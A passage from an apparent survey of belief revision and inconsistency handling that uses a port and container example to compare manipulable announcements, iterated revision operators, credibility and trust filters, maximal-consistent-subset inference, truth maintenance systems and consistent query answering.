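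The swap depends on the other two disagreements. If port A believed only that the container is safe and port B only that it is not, no announcement could swap their opinions. Port A would give up its belief only if the message implied "not safe", port B would do so only if it implied "safe", and no consistent message implies both. Hunter and his co-authors use this case to prove that, for any number of reasoners above one, some instances have no solution. They also prove that, with m basic sentences and therefore 2ᵐ possible worlds, some set of conflicting goals has a solution for any number of reasoners below 2ᵐ.

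Eiter and colleagues found an exact condition for operators that, like all AGM operators, rank every pair of worlds. A solution exists if and only if the announcer can find one world for each reasoner such that

- the world assigned to reasoner i satisfies the goal ψᵢ, and
- reasoner i finds that world more plausible than any of the others that violate ψᵢ.

The announcement is then "one of these worlds is the actual one", as in the message to the two ports, and it never needs more than n alternatives. Every solvable instance also has a unique weakest solution, which every other solution implies. Eiter and colleagues describe it as the vaguest statement that works. In the herding example, the weakest solution is the broadcast itself. A vaguer statement is useful to a manipulator because it is true in more circumstances and harder to refute.

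### How much protection complexity gives

Eiter and colleagues also worked out how hard it is to decide whether an announcement exists. They compared Dalal's operator with one by Matthew Ginsberg, which takes every maximal part of the belief base that is consistent with the message and keeps only what follows from each of them. At the port, with the message ¬q, this gives {r, ¬q}. Ginsberg's operator leaves some worlds unranked against each other, so it is not an AGM operator.

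| How the reasoners revise | Deciding whether an announcement exists |
| --- | --- |
| Dalal's operator | Σp2-complete |
| Dalal's operator, with every store in disjunctive normal form | NP-complete |
| Ginsberg's operator | EXPTIME-complete |
| Ginsberg's operator, two reasoners only | PSPACE-complete |

A store is in disjunctive normal form if it is a list of alternatives, each of which affirms or denies some basic sentences. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, even if finding one may take a long search. In Σp2, the check may itself require solving NP problems. PSPACE limits the memory a program may use but not its running time. A "complete" problem is as hard as any in its class. Every correct program for an EXPTIME-complete problem takes exponential time on some instances. The Σp2 upper bound extends beyond Dalal's operator to every AGM operator for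 which comparing two worlds is about as easy as it is for Dalal's.

These results offer little protection, because they describe the hardest instances and a manipulator can pick an easy one. Somebody who wants to mislead two ports about one container, for example, needs only a handful of sentences. Hunter and his co-authors built a program called AnnB that finds announcements by trying combinations of worlds. For two reasoners, there are only 64 pairs of worlds with three basic sentences, but about a trillion with twenty. They found that small instances ran well enough to control simulated robots, while running times for large ones "quickly become unmanageable". They published no systematic timings.

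The problem also requires more than most manipulators need, which is a single announcement that achieves every goal. A manipulator might be content to fool most of the listeners, or might send several messages. If there is only one listener, or if the goals are compatible, no search is needed. The complexity also hinders defenders, because proving that no announcement could split a group of reasoners means solving the same problem, which is listed as hard in the table.

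Two other obstacles seem more serious for the announcer. First, the problem takes every reasoner's beliefs and ordering as given, but a real manipulator would have to discover them. Second, under Ginsberg's operator, some solvable instances probably have no solution short enough to broadcast, because if a short one always existed, EXPTIME would lie inside the class Σp3, which few complexity theorists expect.

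### Sequences of messages

Most reasoners receive many messages, but the AGM postulates constrain little beyond the first. Booth and Meyer (2006), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, explain why in terms of possible worlds. The AGM construction determines which worlds the reasoner finds most plausible after a message, but not how it should rank the rest, and its response to the next message depends on that ranking.

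Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates in 1997. They replaced the belief set with a belief state E, which includes a plausibility ordering of worlds. B(E) is the set of beliefs in that state, and E*φ*ψ is the state after E receives the message φ and then ψ.

| Postulate | Formal statement | In plain words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | If ψ implies φ, then B(E*φ*ψ) = B(E*ψ) | A more specific message makes the earlier one redundant. |
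| C2 | If ψ implies ¬φ, then B(E*φ*ψ) = B(E*ψ) | A message that contradicts the previous one cancels it. |
| C3 | If φ ∈ B(E*ψ), then φ ∈ B(E*φ*ψ) | If the reasoner would believe φ after ψ alone, it still does when φ arrives first. |
| C4 | If ¬φ ∉ B(E*ψ), then ¬φ ∉ B(E*φ*ψ) | If ψ alone would not make the reasoner reject φ, it does not do so when φ arrives first. |

A message φ must keep the φ-worlds in the same order among themselves, and likewise the ¬φ-worlds. It can only move φ-worlds up relative to ¬φ-worlds.

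The change from belief sets to belief states was necessary because, as Freund and Lehmann showed, C2 contradicts the AGM postulates if K is just a belief set. When a port receives a logical falsehood, Success puts it in the one inconsistent belief set. If a logical truth follows, every port must respond to it in the same way, because they all now have the same belief set. But C2 requires each port to return to the beliefs it had before the falsehood. Booth and Meyer avoid this contradiction by allowing only consistent messages.

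Under C2, the later of two contradictory messages prevails, which helps honest sources as much as liars. If the port believes that the container is safe, hears that it is not, and then hears a retraction, C2 and Vacuity together restore exactly the beliefs it started with, including its belief in the inspection, but not the ordering.

Many operators satisfy the postulates. The three best known for this purpose differ in how much a message φ reorders the worlds that the reasoner does not currently believe in.

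| Operator | What a message φ does to the ordering |
| --- | --- |
| Natural revision (Craig Boutilier) | The most plausible φ-worlds move to the top, and nothing else changes. |
| Restrained revision (Booth and Meyer) | The most plausible φ-worlds move to the top. Lower down, φ-worlds move ahead only of ¬φ-worlds that were exactly as plausible. |
| Lexicographic revision (Abhaya Nayak) | Every φ-world moves above every ¬φ-world. |

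Natural revision makes the smallest change to the ordering that the postulates allow, and lexicographic revision the largest.

Suppose the port has no information about a container's valve and seal, so all four combinations are equally plausible. It receives a ("the valve is sound"), then b ("the seal is sound"), and then "they are not both sound". In the table, > means "more plausible than", and braces group equally plausible worlds.

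| After the message | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | {ab, a¬b} > {¬ab, ¬a¬b} | {ab, a¬b} > {¬ab, ¬a¬b} | {ab, a¬b} > {¬ab, ¬a¬b} |
| b | ab > a¬b > {¬ab, ¬a¬b} | ab > a¬b > ¬ab > ¬a¬b | ab > ¬ab > a¬b > ¬a¬b |
| not both | believes a and ¬b | believes a and ¬b | believes ¬a and b |

A port that uses natural or restrained revision concludes that the seal is faulty, and one that uses lexicographic revision concludes that the valve is. If the reports on the valve and the seal arrive in the opposite order, the two conclusions are swapped. A manipulator who knows which operator the port uses can therefore choose which part it believes to be faulty just by delaying a message, without writing or altering any.

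Each operator also has a standard counterexample, which shows how to attack it. In Darwiche and Pearl's counterexample to natural revision, observers see an animal that looks like a bird, and as it comes closer they see that it is red. An expert then tells them that it is not a bird. Natural revision makes them stop believing that it is red, because a message that conflicts with the current beliefs cancels the effect of the message before it. A manipulator may therefore be able to make such a reasoner drop a recent true report without disputing it, by making any surprising claim on another subject.

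Booth and Meyer object to lexicographic revision with an example in which visitors to a wildlife park see a red creature in the distance. A local tells them that if it is red, it is a bird. When it comes closer, they see that it is plainly not a bird. Lexicographic revision gives the newer messages priority, so the visitors must conclude that the creature was not red, giving up their own observation because of a stranger's generalisation. Restrained revision lets them keep the observation. The objection to restrained revision uses a murder that the police believe either John or Mary committed, but not both. The police receive persuasive evidence against John, then persuasive evidence against Mary. Restrained revision clears John, so whoever supplies the evidence against Mary gets him released without mentioning him. Darwiche and Pearl think the police should now suspect both.

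The unrestored ordering can also lead the port to believe a lie again after it has been retracted. Suppose the port believes that the container is safe (q) and arrived on Tuesday (r). It files its inspection records by date, so if the date turned out to be wrong, it would have no view on whether the container was safe. Its ordering is qr > ¬qr > {q¬r, ¬q¬r}. A manipulator announces that the container is not safe, someone retracts the claim, and the port later learns that the date was wrong.

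| After the message | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ¬q (the lie) | ¬qr > qr > {q¬r, ¬q¬r} | ¬qr > qr > ¬q¬r > q¬r | ¬qr > ¬q¬r > qr > q¬r |
| q (the retraction) | qr > ¬qr > {q¬r, ¬q¬r} | qr > ¬qr > ¬q¬r > q¬r | qr > q¬r > ¬qr > ¬q¬r |
| ¬r (the date was wrong) | no view on safety | not safe | safe |

After the retraction, all three ports believe exactly what they believed before the lie. But under restrained revision, the lie has broken a tie between two worlds further down the ordering, and the retraction doesn't undo that. When the port learns about the date, it concludes that the container is unsafe because of a claim it had stopped believing. Booth and Meyer prove that this holds generally for restrained revision, and they list it among the method's preservation properties because it retains older information. Lexicographic revision instead gives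 priority to the newer information, and a port that uses it is now more confident that the container is safe than if nobody had lied and retracted the lie.

### Which belief states a manipulator can reach

Postulates restrict what a single message may do, whereas a patient manipulator wants to know where a long sequence of messages can lead. Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, studies ten operators from this angle. He treats a belief state as an ordering of worlds and asks which orderings some sequence of consistent messages can produce. He calls the answers abilities, and five of them bear on manipulation:

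- Plastic: messages can turn any belief state into any other, except the flat one in which all worlds are equally plausible.
- Dogmatic: messages can make any chosen set of worlds the most plausible, with all other worlds equally implausible.
- Believer: messages can make any chosen set of worlds the most plausible, with the rest in any order.
- Correcting: messages can reverse the order of any two worlds.
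- Amnesic: messages can produce the flat state, in which the reasoner believes nothing beyond logical truths.

Liberatore presents these as abilities that an application may need, and he stresses that the same ability can help in one setting and harm in another. His results for languages with at least two basic sentences are as follows.

| Operators | Plastic | Dogmatic | Believer | Correcting | Amnesic |
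| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural, restrained, lexicographic | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Very radical, severe, moderate severe, deep severe | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Full meet, plain severe | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Radical | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

All ten operators are correcting. A message that fully describes a single world is normally enough to rank that world above the others, by the same argument from Success.

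The operators in the top row lack the other four abilities because they can split a group of equally plausible worlds but never merge two groups. Once two worlds differ in plausibility, they can never be equally plausible again. After any message about q, lexicographic and restrained revision leave no q-world and ¬q-world equally plausible. From then on, a port that uses either operator always believes q or believes ¬q. A manipulator who wants to keep the port undecided can switch it between the two beliefs but cannot return it to doubt, and neither can an honest inspector who has discovered that nobody knows whether the container is safe.

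Very radical revision keeps the φ-worlds in order and puts all the ¬φ-worlds together on one bottom level. Liberatore proves that it is plastic by giving a recipe for reaching any target state. The recipe is the same wherever the reasoner starts, so the manipulator doesn't need to know the port's beliefs. It uses one message for each level of the target, so at most eight for a port with three basic sentences. The three severe operators in the same row are also plastic, but Liberatore's recipe for them begins with a message that depends on the reasoner's current ordering.

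The opening message in such a sequence can look harmless. Suppose a port that uses very radical revision receives a full description of what it already believes: the container was inspected, is safe and arrived on Tuesday. Its beliefs don't change, so a check that compared them before and after the message would find no difference. But all the other worlds drop to the same level of plausibility, and the port loses every distinction it had made among them. If it is then told that the container is not safe, it can't tell which of the remaining worlds is closest to its old view, so it also gives up its beliefs about the inspection and the arrival date. Full meet revision fails in the same way because it puts the most plausible φ-worlds on one level and all other worlds on another.

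Only radical revision is amnesic, but it violates Success. Liberatore proves that no operator can be amnesic if the reasoner always believes the message and never changes its state in response to a logical truth. A reasoner in the flat state believes only logical truths, so if it believes the message that brought it there, that message was a logical truth. But a logical truth changes nothing, so the state must have been flat already.

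Radical revision treats the worlds at the bottom of the ordering as impossible. If a message describes one of those worlds in full, the reasoner goes into the flat state instead of believing or ignoring the message. So one announcement of something the port has ruled out is enough to make it lose all its beliefs.

Using more than one revision operator can make a reasoner easier to steer. Liberatore notes that lexicographic and full meet revision are plastic together, although neither is alone. Full meet revision can merge levels that lexicographic revision cannot, and lexicographic revision can then build any ordering from the result. A port that switched between the two would be easier to steer than one that used only one of them.

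## Judging a message before accepting it

A port can make itself harder to steer by judging each message before revising its beliefs. It then gives up the Success postulate, so a message that contradicts its beliefs may leave them unchanged. Logicians call this non-prioritized belief change, because new information no longer takes automatic priority over old. *Non-prioritized Belief Change* (Fermé, Garapa and Reis, 2026) is a book-length overview of the models. The main ones differ in what the reasoner consults to judge a message and in whether it can accept part of one.

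### Core beliefs and credible messages

David Makinson's screened revision (1997) starts from a list X of sentences that the reasoner wants to protect. The reasoner's core beliefs are the sentences on the list that it currently believes, X ∩ K. If a message contradicts the core beliefs, the reasoner ignores it. Otherwise it revises by the message while keeping every core belief. For the port's base and the message ¬q, screened revision gives the following results.

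| Core beliefs | Does ¬q contradict the core? | Base afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r | no | any of the three AGM results |
| p→q | no | {p→q, r, ¬q}: the inspection never took place |
| p | no | {p, r, ¬q}: the rule fails |
| p and p→q | yes | {p, p→q, r}: nothing changes |

A port that protects only the rule can still lose the belief that the container is safe, and it must then give up the inspection record. Protecting the rule does stop one trick that works on an AGM port, which is to announce "the container was inspected and is not safe". The port ignores that message because it contradicts the rule.

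A sentence on the list has no effect until the port believes it. After that, no message can make the port stop believing it. Suppose the list contains "the seal is intact" and the port has no opinion about the seal. If a manipulator announces that the seal is intact, the port believes it and then ignores every correction.

Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, start from a set C of credible sentences:

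K∘φ = K*φ if φ is in C, and K∘φ = K otherwise.

If ¬q is credible, the port carries out an ordinary AGM revision and ends up with one of the three usual results. If ¬q is not credible, the port still believes that the container is safe. Since this definition would allow any set C, however odd, Hansson and colleagues consider conditions on it, including these:

- Single sentence closure: if a sentence is credible, so is everything it implies. A port that refuses "not safe" must therefore also refuse "inspected and not safe".
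- Disjunctive completeness: if "φ or ψ" is credible, so is φ or ψ.
- Element consistency: no contradiction is credible.
- Expansive credibility: every sentence that does not contradict K is credible. This restores the Vacuity postulate.

They prove that C meets the first three conditions exactly when there is a set of core beliefs such that a message is credible unless the core implies its negation. Equivalently, one can list the possible worlds that the reasoner takes seriously and call a message credible if it is true in at least one of them.

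In this version, unlike Makinson's, the core determines only whether the port accepts a message and doesn't restrict the revision that follows. Suppose the core is p→q. The message ¬q is credible because the container might never have been inspected. But the AGM step may then keep p and drop the rule, so the port ends up believing "inspected and not safe", which it would have rejected as a message. Hansson and colleagues see a good case for excluding such results. A postulate called Regularity excludes them by requiring every belief in the result to be credible. It still permits {r, ¬q}, which leaves open the possibility that the container was inspected and is unsafe. Strong regularity also excludes that set, leaving only {p→q, r, ¬q}, as in screened revision.

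Dropping Success also causes a problem for Subexpansion, one of the two supplementary AGM postulates. Suppose the port finds "not safe" incredible and has no view on whether the container came from Lisbon. Refusing "not safe" leaves its beliefs unchanged, and they are compatible with the container having come from Lisbon. Subexpansion then requires the port to believe that the container came from Lisbon if it receives the message "not safe and from Lisbon". Since the port accepts or rejects each message as a whole, it must also believe that the container is not safe. A manipulator could therefore get any incredible claim accepted by attaching an irrelevant detail. Hansson and colleagues, who illustrate the problem with a living dinosaur in Australia, replace the postulate with a guarded version that applies only if the reasoner accepts the first claim when it arrives alone.

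*System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) adds a middle level of credibility. If ¬q is at that level, the port stops believing q but does not adopt ¬q. This suits a report that is credible enough to cast doubt on q but not to establish ¬q. It also means that a manipulator with a moderately credible story can make the port give up a belief, but cannot make it accept the opposite.

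### Weighing a message and accepting part of it

In semi-revision, the reasoner adds the message to its base and then consolidates, which means removing enough sentences to make the base consistent again. This needs no list of credible sentences. The message can be removed just as the old beliefs can, so the port drops whichever of p, p→q and ¬q it values least, and if it drops ¬q, it has rejected the message.

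A message that the port rejects can still make it stop believing q, provided the message is as credible as the weakest belief behind q. If the port values its rule and the message equally, and the inspection record more than either, then {p, p→q, r} and {p, r, ¬q} are equally good. The port keeps only what they share, {p, r}, and has no view on whether the container is safe. If the rule, the message and the inspection record all tie, it keeps only {r}.

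Like external revision, this construction works only for belief bases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reasoner with a belief set must judge the message before revising.

Selective revision allows the reasoner to accept part of a message. A function f replaces the message with something it implies, and the reasoner revises by that:

K∘φ = K*f(φ)

If f(φ) is φ itself, the reasoner accepts the whole message. If f(φ) is a logical truth, a reasoner with consistent beliefs learns nothing and has in effect rejected the message. If f always returns either φ or a logical truth, the result is credibility-limited revision.

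The method offers little of use between those extremes for the plain message ¬q, but it helps with compound messages. Suppose somebody who knows about leaks but not about inspections reports that the container was inspected and is not safe. The port can set f(p and ¬q) = ¬q and revise only by the claim that the container is not safe. It may then conclude that the container was never inspected, which accepting the full message would have ruled out.

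Aravanis and Koutras (2026), in *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update*, extend the idea to updating, where a message reports a change in the world. In their example, a robot has to move a cup to a table and fill it, but the cup may be broken. Either way, the cup ends up on the table, but it is full only if it was intact. The part of the message that the reasoner accepts therefore depends on the initial situation. In one version of their theory, the reasoner always accepts the most informative part that is credible. They add that most work on non-prioritized change has concerned revision rather than updating.

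### Trusting a source on some questions

None of these methods uses the identity of the sender. In Hunter's *Belief Revision and Trust* (2014), the reasoner weakens each message according to what it trusts the source to know. For each source, it divides the possible worlds into groups and trusts the source to tell apart worlds in different groups but not worlds in the same group. When a message φ arrives, the reasoner revises its beliefs by the proposition that the actual world is in one of the groups containing at least one world where φ is true.

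Suppose an engineer knows about container safety but nothing about arrival dates. The port divides its eight worlds into two groups, four where the container is safe and four where it is not.

| The engineer's message | What the port revises by |
| --- | --- |
| It is not safe. | It is not safe. |
| It did not arrive on Tuesday. | A logical truth, so nothing changes. |
| It is not safe and did not arrive on Tuesday. | It is not safe. |
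| If it is safe, it did not arrive on Tuesday. | A logical truth, so nothing changes. |

The conditional in the last row is true in some worlds of both groups, so the port learns nothing from it. If the port puts all eight worlds in one group, it ignores everything the engineer reports, and if it puts each world in its own group, it follows ordinary AGM revision. Hunter uses groups of worlds rather than lists of topics because expertise can depend on circumstances. For example, a doctor may be an expert on lung infections in factory workers but not in space shuttle crews.

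Weakening a message limits what the port accepts, but not what it then infers. Even though the port doesn't trust the engineer at all about inspections, her report that the container is unsafe can still lead it to conclude that nobody inspected the container.

Weakening also doesn't guarantee that the port keeps its other beliefs. In Hunter's main example, a doctor tells a patient that the patient has a throat infection and that the diamond in the patient's necklace is fake. The patient, who trusts the doctor only about health, had believed the opposite on both points. Hunter concludes that the patient now believes in the infection and still believes that the diamond is real. However, the ordering he assumes treats all worlds that conflict with the patient's old beliefs as equally plausible, so by his own definition the patient should have no opinion about the diamond. To get the intended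 result, the ordering must rank "infected with a real diamond" as more plausible than "infected with a fake one".

The model also covers only expertise. Hunter points out that dishonesty has to be treated differently, because someone who suspects a source of lying has little reason to believe any part of the message.

### Sources that disagree

When several sources report at once, Hunter's reasoner weakens each message separately, then revises its beliefs using all of them together. This works as long as the sources have different fields of expertise. If the port trusts two engineers about safety and they contradict each other, no possible world fits both reports.

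Hunter therefore replaces the groups with distances. The distance between two worlds measures how strongly the reasoner trusts a source to tell them apart. The reasoner treats two worlds as indistinguishable to a source if the distance between them is at most some threshold. It starts the threshold at zero and raises it until at least one world fits all the weakened reports.

In Hunter's example, a patient consults a general practitioner and a specialist. The patient trusts both at level 2 about ear infections, but trusts the practitioner only at level 1 about skin cancer and the specialist at level 2. If the doctors disagree about skin cancer, the patient disregards what the practitioner says about it at threshold 1 and believes the specialist. If they disagree about an ear infection, the conflict lasts until threshold 2, where the patient ignores both doctors completely.

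The threshold applies to every claim in the reports, including undisputed ones. Suppose the specialist reports an ear infection and skin cancer, and the practitioner denies only the ear infection. At threshold 2 the patient ignores the cancer diagnosis too. A manipulator could therefore suppress a true report by contradicting its source on another subject.

In *Source-Sensitive Belief Change*, Ebrahimi (2017) pairs each input sentence with the source that asserts it. Each pair has a degree of reliability, and each belief has a degree of entrenchment on the same scale. Reliability belongs to the pair because an expert may be reliable only in their own science. A source can't be more reliable about a claim than about something the claim implies. For example, an engineer is at most as reliable on "inspected and not safe" as on "not safe".

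A source can make the reasoner drop a belief only if its reliability on that sentence exceeds the belief's entrenchment. Suppose the port's belief that the container is safe has entrenchment 5. On questions of safety, whichever way they answer, the engineer has reliability 7 and an anonymous caller has 2. If the engineer reports that the container is not safe, the port removes q and adds ¬q. If the caller does, nothing changes. (Ebrahimi's background logic is paraconsistent, so the port could also add ¬q without removing q.)

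### When a filter protects an error

The main objection to all these methods is that someone must still decide, outside the logic, which beliefs are core, which messages are credible or how far to trust each source. Hunter does not model how a reasoner learns to trust. Ebrahimi takes reliabilities as given and leaves calculating them to another field of research. If the port makes these choices well, it is safer than one that uses AGM revision, but bad choices may mean it never corrects a false belief.

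Suppose the container is leaking, and the port has made both the inspection record and the rule core beliefs. It rejects the first report of the leak, which leaves its beliefs unchanged. It then rejects every later report for the same reason, so any number of independent witnesses have no more effect than one.

The error can also spread to other messages. Suppose the port adds a true sentence to its core, "if the gauge reads red, the container is not safe". The core then implies that the gauge does not read red, so the port rejects a correct report that it does. A port that followed AGM would have believed the first witness.

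A defender of filters can reply that the core should be very small. PhilArchive's abstract of Makinson's paper describes the protected material as a priori, meaning independent of experience. Arithmetic might qualify, but a rule about inspected containers would not. The port could then always correct its beliefs about containers, but a liar could change them just as easily.

Most other replies let the filter change. In *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (2024), each belief state has its own set of credible sentences, so a port may later accept a message that it refuses today. This helps only if something else changes the port's belief state in the meantime. If the port refuses every message relevant to the container, its set of credible sentences may never change.

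In *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, Booth and Varzinczak (2026) let a reasoner accept a claim once it comes with an explanation. In their example, someone hears that their five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles and doesn't believe it, but becomes willing to accept it after learning that the King visited a local school that day.

The formal version gives each world a lower rank and an upper rank, though the lower rank may be the larger number. A message selects a world if the message is true there and the world's lower rank is at most the upper rank of every world where the message is true. Suppose a leak with no known cause has lower rank 5 and upper rank 1, and a leak from a cracked valve has 3 for both. The message "not safe" is true in both worlds, but neither has a lower rank of 1 or less, so the message selects no world and the port refuses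 it. The message "not safe, because of a cracked valve" is true only in the second world, whose lower and upper ranks are equal, so the message selects that world and the port accepts it.

This violates single sentence closure, because the longer message is credible but implies "not safe", which is not credible. People do often wait for an explanation before they believe something strange, and an explanation gives the port more to check. But a liar can invent a cracked valve as easily as a leak. The port believes only the longer story, even though it can never be more probable than the shorter one it contains.

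Improvement operators, which Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez proposed in 2008, allow evidence to accumulate. A message makes some of the worlds where it is true more plausible, even if the reasoner doesn't yet believe the message. If each report of a leak makes the ¬q-worlds one level more plausible, the port eventually accepts that the container is unsafe. But one person repeating a lie has the same effect as several independent witnesses, unless the port also tracks who sent each report.

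Trust can change too. Hunter mentions a large literature on reputation systems, which rate sources by their past behaviour, and suggests that they could supply the trust his model needs. A manipulator can exploit such a system by sending true reports about unimportant matters and then lying about an important container. Working out which past reports were true is a harder problem. If the port rates sources by how well they agree with its own beliefs, an honest engineer loses trust each time she reports a real leak that the port doesn't believe exists. To rate her fairly, the port needs evidence from outside its own store, which may mean sending somebody to open the container.

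## Reasoning from the consistent parts of an inconsistent store

A port that revises or filters has to choose which sentence to give up each time a conflict arises. It can avoid this choice and still use classical logic by keeping every sentence, including the message, and never using conflicting sentences as premises in the same argument.

### Cautious and bold inference

The standard method uses maximal consistent subsets, the largest consistent parts of the store, which consolidation also picks from. The store {p, p→q, r, ¬q} has three such subsets.

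| Subset | What it leaves out | What it implies about the container |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {p, p→q, r} | the message | inspected and safe |
| {p, r, ¬q} | the rule | inspected and not safe |
| {p→q, r, ¬q} | the inspection record | not inspected and not safe |

In *On inference from inconsistent premisses*, Rescher and Manor (1970) used the maximal consistent subsets of an inconsistent store to define what it implies, without deleting anything. An inevitable consequence follows from every such subset, and a weak consequence follows from at least one. Many later writers call the first kind of inference cautious or skeptical and the second bold or credulous.

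A cautious port believes r but neither q nor ¬q. It also believes "if the container is safe, it was inspected", because every subset contains either p or ¬q. This cautious approach would be Ginsberg's operator if every subset had to include the message. A bold port accepts r, q, ¬q, p and ¬p. It accepts neither the single sentence "q and ¬q" nor z, because no single subset implies either of them. It avoids explosion by never joining conclusions from different subsets.

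Rescher and Manor found cautious inference too narrow to capture the content of a store and bold inference too broad, because bold inference can return contradictory conclusions. *Argumentative inference in uncertain and inconsistent knowledge bases* (2013) proposes a compromise that accepts a sentence if some subset supports it and none supports its negation. In the container example, this adds nothing to cautious inference, because every subset implies each basic sentence or its negation. Suppose the store also contains "if the container is not safe, the crew needs masks". Two of the subsets now imply that the crew needs masks, and the one that implies the container is safe implies nothing about masks. A port that uses cautious inference draws no conclusion about masks, while one that uses argumentative inference hands them out.

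Batens (2003), in *A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations*, notes that this method never yields both a sentence and its negation. Its conclusions can still be jointly inconsistent. Suppose three witnesses disagree about the container's colour, so no two of their reports are consistent. One says that it is red and was inspected (p), another that it is green and that inspected containers are safe (p→q), and the third that it is blue and not safe (¬q). No report implies the negation of p, p→q or ¬q, so the port accepts all three of these claims, which together form its original contradiction.

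### Wording and priorities

The results depend on how the clerk writes the sentences down. If the clerk enters the inspection and the arrival date on one line, as "p and r", the store becomes {p and r, p→q, ¬q}. The conjunction means the same as the two separate lines did, but {p→q, ¬q} is now a maximal consistent subset, and it does not imply r. A cautious port therefore stops believing that the container arrived on Tuesday, although nobody has disputed the date.

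One defense of this is that separate lines record separate grounds, as in belief bases, and that a clerk who puts two claims on one line is treating them as claims to be kept or rejected together. That is reasonable when the layout reflects where the claims came from, but the clerk may just have been saving space.

Wording also matters if the port prefers the subsets with the most sentences. The three subsets in the table are the same size, but if the clerk also enters the rule in its equivalent form "if the container is not safe, it was not inspected", the subsets that keep the rule gain a sentence, so the port prefers them and concludes that the rule holds.

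Choosing by priority is less arbitrary. Rescher and Manor already let the reasoner prefer some subsets and believe whatever follows from every preferred one. In a later version by Gerhard Brewka, the reasoner ranks its sentences, keeps as many as it consistently can from the top level, and then works downwards. The logic in Roos's *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (2024) also draws its conclusions from preferred maximal consistent subsets.

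Suppose the port ranks the rule first, then the message, the inspection record and the arrival date. It keeps the rule and the message, skips the record, which conflicts with them, and keeps the date. In *Inconsistency management and prioritized syntax-based entailment*, Benferhat, Cayrol and colleagues contrast this with methods that ignore everything below a certain level once a conflict appears. Such a method would lose the arrival date along with the inspection record. They call this loss the drowning effect.

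### Truth maintenance

Truth maintenance systems are programs that record how a reasoner reached each conclusion, so that it can find out which conclusions a contradiction affects. Jon Doyle published an influential one in 1979. It marks each sentence "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed, which is weaker than believing the negation). A justification lists the sentences that must be in, and those that must be out, for a conclusion to be in. At the port, it would work as follows:

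1. The port enters p with the justification that "the record is wrong" is out, and p→q with the justification that "the rule has an exception" is out. It enters r without conditions.
2. It derives q and records p and p→q as the justification.
3. The message ¬q arrives and the port enters it without conditions. Both q and ¬q are now in, which the system registers as a contradiction.
4. The system traces q back through its justification to two assumptions, p and p→q. It never examines r.
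5. It picks one of them as the culprit, say p, and adds a justification for "the record is wrong" that depends on p→q. Now p goes out, and q goes out with it.

If the port later discovers an exception to the rule, it drops p→q. It then no longer has a reason to distrust the record, so p is restored without anyone entering it again.

Doyle's system keeps all the sentences but reasons from only one consistent subset at a time. Johan de Kleer found this too restrictive for diagnosing faults in electronic circuits, where a program has to compare several incompatible explanations. In *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986), he argues that a contradiction between two assumptions rules out only the conclusions that need both, so a program can go on reasoning from each assumption separately.

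His system gives each sentence a label, which lists the smallest sets of assumptions from which the sentence follows. A set of assumptions that leads to a contradiction is a nogood, and the system removes it, and any larger set containing it, from every label. At the port there are four assumptions:

- A: the inspection record is right.
- B: the rule is right.
- C: the arrival date is right.
- D: the message is right.

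| Sentence | Label | Derivation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | {A} | stored |
| p→q | {B} | stored |
| r | {C} | stored |
| ¬q | {D} | the message |
| q | {A, B} | p and p→q |
| ¬p | {B, D} | p→q and ¬q |
| q or z | {A, B} | q, by addition |
| z | empty | "q or z" and ¬q, which together need the nogood {A, B, D} |

The proof of z now fails at its last line. The port can also answer conditional questions quickly. To find out whether q holds if the record, the rule and the date are all correct, it only has to check whether any set in q's label is a subset of {A, B, C}.

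The largest sets of assumptions that do not contain the nogood are {A, B, C}, {A, C, D} and {B, C, D}, which correspond to the three maximal consistent subsets. If the program has recorded all the relevant derivations, a sentence is a bold consequence if its label is not empty. It is a cautious consequence if each of these largest sets contains at least one set from the sentence's label.

The labels also make it easy to use new evidence. If somebody opens the container and confirms the leak, the port can treat ¬q as a fact instead of an assumption. The nogood then shrinks to {A, B}, q's label becomes empty, and the port knows that the record or the rule is wrong.

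The disadvantage is that labels can grow exponentially with the number of assumptions. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of n assumptions, which is 16 at the port but over a billion for thirty assumptions. De Kleer recommends the system for tasks that require exploring many of the possible solutions, and says that finding just a few takes extra work. *Focusing ATMS Problem-Solving* uses a cost function to direct the search. The number of sets its algorithm explores grows only polynomially with the number of assumptions, even on problems whose full labels are exponentially large.

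*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) argues that builders of reasoning systems should return to these early programs. AGM offers little guidance on data structures or algorithms, and exact AGM revision takes too much computation for large stores in the worst case. The early programs ran in practice but lacked a theory of which changes are rational.

Some designers of AI agents have begun to borrow from them. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) proposes that when a source changes, an agent should recheck everything that depends on it and everything that depends on checks it failed earlier. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes a multi-agent system for automating research that keeps similar records of what supports each claim. The system marks a claim as contested when evidence contradicts it but does not record nogoods. At the port, it would flag the dispute over q without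 noting that the record, the rule and the message cannot all be right.

### Consistent query answering

Database researchers apply cautious inference to tables. A table usually has a key, such as the flight number, and may hold only one row for each key value. The airline's table breaks this rule because it lists two departure times for one flight. A repair is what remains of the database after removing just enough rows to satisfy the rule, so here there are two repairs, one with each departure time. A consistent answer is one that holds in every repair. Both repairs have the flight leaving before 13:00, so "before 13:00" is a consistent answer, but there is none for the exact departure time.

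Thirty flights with two rows each produce over a billion repairs, but for some questions a program can avoid listing them by rewriting the question. Suppose one table gives each container's yard, another gives each yard's guard, and someone at the port asks whether any container is in a yard with a guard. Container 17 is listed in both the north yard and the south yard. The program can run one ordinary query on the uncorrected tables to check whether there is a container for which every listed yard has a guard. If both yards have guards, the answer is yes in every repair, even though nobody knows which yard container 17 is in.

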